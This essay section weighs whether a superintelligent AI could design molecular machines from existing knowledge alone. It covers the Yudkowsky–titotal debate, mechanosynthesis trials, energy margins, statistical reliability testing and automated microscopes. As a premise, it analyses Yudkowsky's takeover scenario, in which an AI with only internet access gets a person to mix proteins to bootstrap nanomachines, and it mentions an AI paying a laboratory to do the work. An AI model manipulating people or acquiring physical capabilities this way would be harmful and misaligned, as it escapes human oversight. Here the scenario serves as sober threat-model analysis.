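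If all four premises are true, the AI has to run experiments. Each premise faces a serious objection, but some objections are much stronger than others.

### Getting more out of the same data

Yudkowsky thinks that a good enough reasoner needs far less data than people suppose. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a human civilisation in which Einsteins are common. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and astronomers record a grid of 4.2 million bits. From this grid and a few more that arrive at ten-year intervals, people work out that the senders' space has five dimensions, and then much of its physics. They break into the senders' computer networks, solve the local equivalent of protein folding, trick someone into mixing some vials, and build nanomachines. The senders think much more slowly than the humans, and all this takes three of the senders' days.

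Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that observations have to be fit for the purpose. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. No number of webcam frames would separate the two effects. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance and shield it from draughts. The essay also includes pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal later reveals are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

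Yudkowsky concedes part of this in his story. He accepts that each new bit can eliminate, on average, no more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In turn, titotal concedes that an AI could discover physical laws much faster than people did, given the same experiments.

Both examples concern the discovery of natural laws, which a machine designer can look up. The designer is short of more particular facts, such as what happens when a certain tool withdraws from a certain surface. Yudkowsky's own measure shows how few of these facts exist. If researchers score a trial only as a success or a failure, and the chance of success is *p*, the trial conveys on average

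H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Each trial of placing a carbon pair on a prepared site gives about 0.35 bits of information. All 763 trials in CBN's papers give about 355 bits in total, the equivalent of 45 letters of ordinary text. More than half of that comes from the trials on bare silicon, where the two outcomes were about equally likely. The microscope images contain far more information, but the company has published only examples of them.

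An AI could add a great deal of indirect evidence. CBN's tool ends in an ethynyl radical, a pair of carbon atoms with an unpaired electron at the tip. Chemists have measured how quickly free ethynyl radicals take hydrogen from small hydrocarbons in a gas, and these reactions need little or no activation energy. A good chemist could infer from this, without any record of mechanosynthesis, that the tool would take hydrogen from a surface. It is therefore too strong to say that no relevant data exist. But the gas measurements can't be used to work out how firmly the tool's legs hold it upright, or which of two neighbouring hydrogen atoms it will take.

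### Known laws, impractical calculations and missing facts

titotal's other main argument is that knowing the laws of physics is different from being able to use them. The example is the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron in a solid. One of the more accurate methods that physicists can afford still missed the gap of diamond by 8% in a 2006 comparison. Its computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, so if a crystal with 100 electrons took 100 minutes, one with 1,000 would take nearly two years. titotal concludes that nobody can promise an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material.

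This is true, but a designer rarely works with arbitrary materials. Experimenters measured diamond's band gap long ago, and how well a bearing works hardly depends on it. The example shows that some questions are out of reach, but the designer still has to find out whether the important ones are among them.

titotal also describes a different obstacle. Even an exact solution of the quantum equations would not give the band gap of a particular block of silicon to someone who did not know its impurities. In another of titotal's examples, an AI has to guess a password and finds a note saying that it is the name of the user's first cat. If nobody has recorded the name, greater intelligence hardly helps.

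Questions about molecular machines therefore fall into three classes. An AI could answer some from known law with a realistic amount of computing. It could answer others in principle, but only with an impractical amount. The rest depend on facts that nobody has recorded. Five examples show how they divide:

| Question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will an ethynyl tool take a hydrogen atom from diamond when pressed against it? | Known law | The new bond is stronger than the old one by about 1.6 electronvolts |
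| Will the shaft of the 206-atom bearing turn freely? | Known law | The estimated barrier is about a thousandth of the thermal energy |
| Which bond breaks first when the germanium tool withdraws from silicon? | Impractical calculation, for now | The two bonds are almost equally strong |
| Will the bearing last a day at room temperature? | Impractical calculation | A direct simulation would take billions of years |
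| What defects lie under the tool on a new workpiece? | Missing fact | Each crystal is different |

The bearing's symmetry makes the second question easier to answer. The energy repeats 42 times in a full turn, so a designer only needs to calculate it over 8.6 degrees. Even if the calculated energy barrier were a hundred times too low, heat would still turn the shaft. This answer assumes that the real bearing has the same structure as the drawing, which depends on how it was made.

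Better methods can move a question out of the second class. Calculating the withdrawal of the germanium tool may become routine within a few years, because few bonds break. A designer could also avoid simulating a whole day of the bearing's operation by finding every weak point and showing that each has a high enough barrier, though the answer would be wrong if the search missed one.

Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that such shortcuts don't always exist. In his view, many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that neither a person nor an AI can find out what they will do without carrying out roughly as much computation as the systems themselves do. But an engineer can look for systems that do allow shortcuts. A shaft that repeats the same small motion 42 times in each turn is a good candidate, much better than a liquid boiling around a floppy molecule.

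Intelligence helps least when facts are missing. An AI could learn from Sung and colleagues' images how common reactive defects were on their diamond, but not where the defects would be on the next crystal. It would have to examine that crystal or design a process that worked wherever the defects were.

### Choosing machines that are easy to predict

Drexler replies to the sceptics that a designer doesn't have to predict everything. A scientist has to explain whatever exists in nature, but an engineer can reject any structure whose behaviour is uncertain and choose one that is easier to calculate. This challenges the first premise, at least if "reliably predict" means predicting how any proposed structure would behave.

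Drexler made this argument about proteins in 1981, when nobody could reliably predict how a natural protein would fold. He suggested that engineers could instead design proteins to fold predictably. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and its measured structure matched the design to about 0.12 nanometres. AlphaFold 2 made accurate predictions routine for natural proteins only 17 years later, so Drexler was right that design could come before general prediction. However, the designers' software used patterns from the Protein Data Bank, and they needed an experiment to learn that the design had worked.

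Yudkowsky argues that weak forces, something like static cling, hold much of biology together, while a designed machine could have strong covalent bonds throughout. He thinks evolution has not found such machines because small mutations seldom lead from one strongly bonded design to another. titotal objects that proteins have covalent bonds along their whole backbone, that the weaker forces mainly hold the fold in place, and that enzymes need to be flexible to work.

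titotal's description of proteins is more accurate, but Yudkowsky's preference for stiff materials would also make prediction easier. A stiff cage has essentially one shape, whereas a floppy chain has an enormous number. The disadvantage appears during assembly. A protein that misfolds can often unfold and try again, but a carbon atom in the wrong place on diamond will usually stay there.

#### A margin that is large enough

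Choosing a predictable structure usually means leaving a margin that covers both the effect of heat and the likely error in the calculation. For one failure in a million at room temperature, heat alone requires the intended reaction to be favored over the closest competing reaction by 0.36 electronvolts. Allowing for a calculation error of 0.2 electronvolts raises the required margin to 0.56 electronvolts.

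Removing hydrogen from silicon easily meets this standard. Barrera and colleagues calculated that moving the atom to the tool lowers the energy by about 2 electronvolts. They used B3LYP, whose average error for barriers is about 0.22 electronvolts, and an error nine times as large would not have changed the predicted direction of the reaction. In the laboratory, the tool took exactly one hydrogen atom in 51 of 52 trials and never left part of itself behind.

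In ten of those 51 trials, however, the tool took the hydrogen from the wrong place. The energy margin could not prevent this, because taking the neighbouring atom lowers the energy by the same 2 electronvolts. Only the tool's position favours one atom over the other, so the designer needs a separate margin for position, through stiffer legs or better aim.

#### A margin that is too small

When the germanium tool delivers carbon to silicon, the bond that has to break is about as strong as the bond that has to form. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium–carbon bond was 0.061 electronvolts stronger than the silicon–carbon bond, yet the germanium–carbon bond was nearly always the one that broke. In the company's other paper, Blue and colleagues got strengths of 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference of 0.029.

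The two calculations disagree by about as much as the smaller difference. Blue and colleagues recognised that such a small difference made the product hard to predict. Under any safety rule, this calculation could have been useful only as a warning to try something else.

Their all-carbon tool had a much larger margin. Its calculated bond strength to the carbon pair was 5.488 electronvolts, about 0.3 more than that of the silicon–carbon bond. They predicted that this tool would keep its carbon and pull silicon out of the surface, and in the experiment it always did, though its shorter legs may have contributed.

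Even this forecast depended on whether the bonds holding a surface silicon atom break together or one at a time, which their strengths do not show. Three bonds, each of about 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts, hold the atom in place. Together they are stronger than the silicon–carbon bond, so the atom would stay if all three had to break at once. Each is only about half as strong as that bond, so the atom could come out if they broke one at a time. Atoms often came out of bare silicon, but Cowie and colleagues think this happened only once in 351 trials on hydrogen-covered silicon, although the tabulated bond strengths are the same for both surfaces.

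The same figures suggest that if diamond binds a carbon pair as strongly as the all-carbon tool does, it would bind the pair about 0.28 electronvolts more strongly than the germanium tool does. That difference is larger than ordinary calculation errors, but only about half the margin needed for one failure in a million at room temperature. A tin atom in place of germanium would widen the margin by binding the carbon more weakly, but it would also attach more weakly to the rest of the cage.

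Drexler's approach therefore works for some steps, and the designer can use only those. Building a complete machine requires a set of reactions that can make every part, with each reaction having margins for energy and position. No one has shown that such a set exists for the bearing.

### What theorists foresaw

Mechanosynthesis offers an unusual test of design from theory, because theorists worked on it for decades before anyone could carry out most of the reactions.

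Some of their forecasts were very good. In 1991, Charles Musgrave, Jason Perry, Ralph Merkle and William Goddard proposed removing hydrogen from diamond with an ethynyl-type radical mounted on a positioning device. They calculated that the reaction would have no energy barrier with isobutane, a small molecule that stood in for the diamond surface. In 2025, Barrera and colleagues used a tool ending in the same kind of radical, and it removed hydrogen as predicted, although from silicon rather than diamond.

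Drexler anticipated much of the equipment too. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* includes a 1990 proposal by Drexler and John Foster to put a designed molecule on the end of a microscope tip, because ordinary tips were poorly controlled. A year later Drexler proposed arrays of such molecules, so that tips with different structures could work in turn on one small sample. Inverted-mode STM follows this plan closely, with many molecules of known structure facing one small workpiece. Drexler planned to use protein-like molecules and an atomic force microscope, with the sample in a liquid, whereas CBN's experiments use small, stiff cages in a vacuum.

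The forecasts for placing carbon are harder to check. In 2004 David Mann and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, simulated a tool that held a carbon pair between two germanium atoms. It left the pair on diamond in only one of five simulations, and a version with silicon in place of germanium never did. In 2006 a more detailed simulation by an overlapping group found that the germanium tool worked reliably. The two results conflict, and no experiment has yet shown which is right, because nobody has reported placing carbon on diamond with a tool of this kind.

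CBN's results on silicon support the general idea that germanium can release a carbon pair. They do not confirm either simulation, because CBN's tool has one germanium atom instead of two and the surface is a different element. The 2004 study also warned that loaded tools might fuse together or pull hydrogen off one another. CBN's tools have an iodine cap on each carbon pair and stand far apart on the surface, which should prevent both problems.

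Theorists did less well at foreseeing which material experimenters could use. Nearly all the members of the Nanofactory Collaboration were theorists, and they concentrated on diamond. They planned to achieve programmable assembly, with many tools working in parallel, by 2023. The one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, abandoned diamond after ten months and turned to silicon, he told titotal. This left years of calculations about diamond tools with no experiment to guide.

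The sceptics' forecasts have a mixed record too. In 2023 titotal wrote that placing even one carbon pair had proved too hard, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Within three years, CBN had published nearly 200 attempts to place a carbon pair, most of them successful. The company used silicon, which titotal had suggested might have been more useful for the theorists too.

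#### The laboratory work in between

Between the 1991 calculation and the 2025 experiment, researchers had to learn how to make a clean, flat workpiece at the end of a probe. Barrera and colleagues tried several methods before settling on etched silicon pyramids. They cleaned tungsten tips with more than 100 volts. They also pressed silicon tips into the sample, passed a current through the contact and slowly pulled the tips away, hoping to draw out a crystal. Getting a good tip this way took between a few hours and a month, and most attempts failed.

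Heating the pyramids also took trial and error. In early tests, small silicon points heated to 1,100 °C for 30 seconds kept a dense layer of contaminants, while others heated to 1,200 °C for two minutes came out clean and flat. On slender probes, silicon atoms moved along the surface until a narrow neck formed below the tip, and the end could then break off. At 1,200 °C, probes about ten times as tall as they were wide collapsed within a minute. The company now makes its probes about one and a half times as tall as they are wide.

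The slender probes collapsed because of a well-known instability, the same one that breaks a stream of water into drops. An AI that knew how fast silicon atoms move at 1,200 °C could have calculated this and started with shorter probes. The contaminants are harder to predict because they depend on what was on that silicon in that laboratory.

The experiments left other difficulties unexplained. The distance a tool has to travel before it takes a hydrogen atom varies from trial to trial, and the researchers can only list possible reasons, such as nearby defects or a slight tilt between the two surfaces. They say a tool has "broken" when its image suddenly disappears, but they don't know what has changed. An AI reading their paper could propose explanations and might well find the right one, but it would need an experiment to tell which one that was.

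This history suggests that an AI could work out some of what is needed without new experiments, but not all of it. Theorists chose the right reactive group and roughly the right equipment decades early, using computers far weaker than today's. They could not foresee which surface experimenters would manage to prepare, and their calculations about carbon placement gave conflicting results. The company's theorists and experimenters also worked side by side, so many of the recent calculations do not count as forecasts.

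### Proofs and molecules

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. These results are strong evidence against any version of the sceptical argument that assumes AI cannot reason well enough to design a molecular machine.

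Mathematics has an advantage over chemistry because a proof can be written so that a computer can check every step without any information about the state of the world. An AI can therefore easily try a vast number of ideas and discard those that fail, and any proof that passes is correct.

In chemistry, the nearest equivalent is a quantum calculation. An AI could propose a tool, calculate its reactions, change an atom and repeat this millions of times without a laboratory. Where known physical laws determine the answer, such a search might find tools with much larger margins than CBN's, or a sequence of steps that no chemist would have thought of.

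A search against an imperfect checker also tends to find the checker's mistakes. Suppose an AI compares a million equally good tools using a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 kcal/mol. The top-ranked tool will typically seem almost 10 kcal/mol (0.42 electronvolts) better than average, only because the method's error happened to favour it. This false advantage grows with the number of designs the AI tries.

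The AI could recalculate the best thousand designs with a more accurate method, which would remove much of the illusion. It could also prefer tools that work by a wide margin in calculations with several unrelated methods. These checks help with the fourth premise, the inaccuracy of theory. They do not supply missing facts, such as whether the crystal in the chamber is ideal, because every method would start from the same assumed surface and tool.

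### Inspection instead of prediction

A builder that can inspect its work does not need to predict every result. CBN's researchers scanned after each approach, so they did not have to calculate exactly how far a tool needed to travel.

Inspection is a kind of measurement, so an AI that relied on it would not be working from existing knowledge alone. But finding a defect on a workpiece is much easier than discovering why defects form. An AI might design a process that worked despite most of the gaps in its knowledge, as long as it had an instrument that could image the atoms and a way to undo mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to need some physical tests, but they don't expect the tests to slow it down much. Their view is probably most plausible for a process of this kind.

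This solution requires a microscope in a vacuum chamber. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI has only an internet connection and someone willing to mix proteins in a beaker. It could not see any atoms until the first machines worked or produced information about their failures. titotal doubts that an AI could design this first protein stage within a few tries, and thinks each later stage would depend on a model of the one before it.

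titotal adds that one impossible stage would defeat the whole plan. That is true of a fixed plan, but an AI that found one stage impractical could look for another route, such as paying an existing laboratory to do the work. It would then face the delays that titotal describes in ordinary research, where people have to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong with the last experiment.

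## How many new experiments would be needed

A designer might run an experiment to choose between rival predictions, correct a model, or prove that a process is reliable. A single trial can be enough to choose between two predictions, but proving that a step almost never fails can take millions of trials.

### Choosing a prediction and correcting a model

Simulations of germanium tools on diamond, for example, have given conflicting predictions. The earlier one implies a success rate of 20%, and the later one perhaps 95%. A success in the laboratory would be nearly five times as likely if the later simulation were right, and a failure would be 16 times as likely if the earlier one were. After three trials with the same outcome, someone with no initial preference would be at least 99% sure which simulation was right.

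Robots already do work of this kind. *Autonomous closed-loop mechanistic investigation of molecular electrochemistry via automation* describes a platform that studies how a cobalt compound reacts with a range of other molecules. For each measurement, a neural network assigns a probability to each of five standard mechanisms. It can identify the true mechanism only if that mechanism is one of the five. Similarly, both simulations of the germanium tool could be wrong.

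Correcting a model takes more trials, because the designer needs a number instead of a choice. If the true success rate is *p*, the margin of error after *n* trials is about

2√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a step that works 93% of the time, 100 trials measure its success rate to within about 5 percentage points, and 2,600 measure it to within 1 point. Recording more than success or failure would help. Alonso Perez and colleagues are training a program to move caesium atoms using the forces, energy loss and current from each attempt. A force curve could show where a calculated energy is wrong, so a few dozen curves might correct a model better than hundreds of yes-or-no results. Fine-tuning a potential has often taken between a few hundred and 2,000 new DFT calculations, but nobody knows how many measurements the equivalent correction would require in mechanosynthesis.

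### The rule of three

Suppose a step fails with probability *q*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn) when *q* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that

q < 3 / n.

CBN's all-carbon tool removed silicon in all 100 trials at 77 kelvin. By the statistical rule of three, this shows only that its failure rate was below about 3%. At a 3% failure rate, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about one time in twenty.

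The table assumes that each trial takes ten minutes and that the microscopes run day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | One microscope | 1,000 microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months | 5 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 57 years | 3 weeks |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million.

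A thousand microscopes might be affordable. At a million dollars each, they would cost a billion dollars, far less than the estimated cost of reproducing the Protein Data Bank. But the rule applies only if the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. If every microscope used tools from one unusually good batch, 3 million successes would be weak evidence of how the next batch would perform.

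### Inspection and repair

If the builder inspects each step and repairs mistakes, a fault remains only when both the step and the repair fail. If each fails less than once in a thousand times, the rate of lasting faults is below one in a million. Researchers can test the step and the repair separately, with 3,000 trials of each. These 6,000 trials would take six weeks on one microscope instead of 57 years, although the combined confidence is slightly lower.

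The researchers would have to make the 3,000 mistakes on purpose, because at a natural rate of one in a thousand, they would need 3 million trials to get that many. Deliberate mistakes may also be easier to repair than accidental ones, especially if nobody understands how the accidental ones happen.

Repair works for hydrogen on silicon. Schofield and colleagues show a pattern in which one hydrogen atom was missing and another that should have been removed was still in place. The operators saw both errors in an image and corrected them with the tip. There is still no equivalent repair for a misplaced carbon pair.

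Repairing a mistake also requires detecting it. In *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces* (Wu, Aapro and colleagues, 2024), neural networks used images to classify whether a reaction had worked, with an accuracy above 97%. That is accurate enough to guide an experiment, but even a 2% error rate would misclassify 60,000 of 3 million trials. To prove a very low failure rate, researchers would need several independent checks of each result.

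### Letting the model choose the next experiment

In active learning, a model picks the experiments that should teach it most. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers train a model on a small set of known results.
2. The model scores a large pool of possible experiments, often by how uncertain it is about each one.
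3. The researchers run the experiment with the best score, or do the equivalent calculation.
4. They add the result to the training set and retrain the model.
5. They repeat the process until the model is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. For example, finding which of 100 possible depths makes a tool react could take 99 trials if the depths are tested in order. Testing the middle depth first, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, takes at most seven. *Materials Informatics* (2026) traces active learning to computer scientists who showed in the late 1980s that a program could learn some rules exponentially faster by choosing its own examples.

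Halving would be risky with CBN's microscope because the reaction depth varies and a first trial that went far too deep could damage the surface. The company's small steps require more approaches but are safer. A sensible program would balance the information from each trial against the chance of ruining the workpiece.

Savings in practice are smaller but still useful. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed laboratories in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The median speedup over a reference strategy was sixfold, and speedups tended to be larger when there were more quantities to adjust. Nair and Foppa also cite a test on a database of computed materials in which models trained on 10% of the entries predicted band gaps about as well as models trained on all of them.

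They doubt that all of the benefit comes from the algorithm, because researchers seldom compare its choice of experiments with a sensible human one. A model's estimates of its own uncertainty may also be poor when it starts with very little data, as it would in mechanosynthesis.

Active learning does little to prove reliability. It favours unusual or difficult cases, so the failure rate in those experiments may be very different from the rate in normal use. The rule of three applies only to repeated trials under the conditions in which the tool will be used.

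### What automated microscopes can do

Preparing an STM tip used to take an expert hours. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of an STM at 4.5 kelvin. After a human operator trained it, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes without further help. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, prepared a different tip in 116 minutes, even though the motor moving it across the sample was partly jammed. A human expert confirmed both results.

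The agents had to work by trial and error. In the second run, the first of two identical voltage pulses made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. The agents also had trouble when the cause of a problem lay outside the information they had. When the motor first jammed, an agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and sent it further. In another run, an agent spent 222 minutes on a dirty surface without success. A person then turned the sample holder by hand, which the agent had no way to do, to expose a new area, and the agent finished in 29 minutes.

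Imaging is also getting faster. *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (Kolev, Rodani and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 36 clean images of hydrogen-covered silicon, with faults added to imitate the effects of bad tips. The models can reconstruct an image from a half or a quarter of the usual scan lines, which cuts scanning time proportionally. The researchers warn that such models can invent features in badly degraded images and recommend them mainly for well-understood surfaces. In a search for mistakes, a model could hide a defect by filling in a missing atom.

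Most automated manipulation so far has used electrons or sideways pushing. Wu and colleagues trained a program to break carbon–bromine bonds in molecules on gold. At a fixed tip position, random voltages and currents succeeded with 43% of the molecules. Over 968 attempts on 328 molecules, the program's success rate rose from 43% to 62%, and one promising setting then worked on 80% of 49 molecules. Each image took about 42 seconds and each voltage pulse 8 seconds. At 50 seconds per trial, 3 million trials would take almost five years on one microscope, not counting the time needed to find molecules and repair tips.

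Newer systems are more selective. *Deep learning driving autonomous molecular reactions with single-bond selectivity* reports a program that breaks chosen carbon–bromine bonds in sequence along four different paths. In *AI-driven single-molecule lithography towards programmable molecular radical lattices*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe one that removes hydrogen from selected molecules to write triangular and honeycomb patterns. The researchers trained it to locate the molecules using just 28 labelled images, which they expanded to 2,280 by cropping, rotating and distorting them.

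What a program learns with one tip may not carry over to another. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues used a program that learns to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. They had to retrain it when they changed the tip, and an operator intervened to recondition the tip during the work. CBN's identical tool molecules should reduce this problem.

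Removing hydrogen from silicon with a voltage is much faster than any of these. Schofield and colleagues give a speed of about 100 atoms a second. At that speed, 3 million removals would take just over eight hours. An image 100 nanometres across covers more than 60,000 hydrogen atoms, so one scan can check many removals. Ten minutes per trial is therefore a limit of the current carbon method, in which every transfer uses up a tool molecule and the researchers inspect each result separately.

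Running several tips in parallel could save more time, but this approach is at an early stage. Schofield and colleagues describe miniature tips that might scan ten times faster than ordinary ones. The next step would be to run two together, then perhaps four or nine. Each tip would need its own control circuit and a way to recognise what it was scanning.

### What automated chemistry laboratories add

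Chemistry robots can run many reactions in parallel. *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis*, a review of older work, describes a robot from Leroy Cronin's team that used six reaction vials at a time to explore 1,000 combinations of ingredients. After each experiment, instruments analysed the mixture and software chose what to try next.

Identifying the products can be harder than making them. The A-Lab attempted three to four compounds a day, but researchers later disputed what it had made. More robots would not have settled the dispute without better analysis of the products.

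Some questions about mechanosynthesis are far better studied in a flask than with a microscope. A thousandth of a mole of a tool molecule contains 6 × 10²⁰ copies, so one ordinary experiment can show how quickly the molecules decompose, or whether 1% of them take part in a side reaction. A designer could screen hundreds of tools this way and test only the best with the microscope. But these experiments can't show how well a tool works when something holds it in place.

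### A first tool and a whole machine

A designer might need only about 110 trials to develop a first tool for diamond. The designer could choose between the simulations with three trials, might find the right depth with ten, and would measure the success rate to within several percentage points with 100. At ten minutes each, these trials would take less than a day, and CBN's 763 published trials would take a little over five days. CBN presumably spent most of its effort making the tools, probes and clean surfaces, and choosing better trials would not remove that work.

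Suppose a whole machine required 50 reactions, each in 20 different surroundings. Showing that the failure rate was below 1% in all 1,000 cases would require 300,000 trials, which would take nearly six years on one microscope or about two days on a thousand.

A good model could reduce this number, because the rule of three also applies to predictions. If a model correctly predicted 300 randomly chosen cases, the designer could be 95% confident that it was wrong about fewer than 1% of such cases. Up to ten of the 1,000 predictions might still be wrong, but inspection during construction might reveal them. The test cases would have to resemble the reactions in the machine, including those at crowded sites.

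Wear is harder to study because researchers need finished devices to test. To show that fewer than one bearing in 1,000 fails during its first day, they would have to run 3,000 bearings for a day without a failure. If each bearing took 100 steps to build, at ten minutes a step, making them all with one microscope would take nearly six years. Running one bearing for 3,000 days would not provide the same evidence, because wear would make an old bearing more likely to fail than a new one.

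This shortage might not last long once fast machines existed. Drexler calculated a speed of more than a million operations a second. At that speed, one device could complete 3 million trials in three seconds, if something could check the results as quickly. But the designer would first have to build that device with much slower tools.
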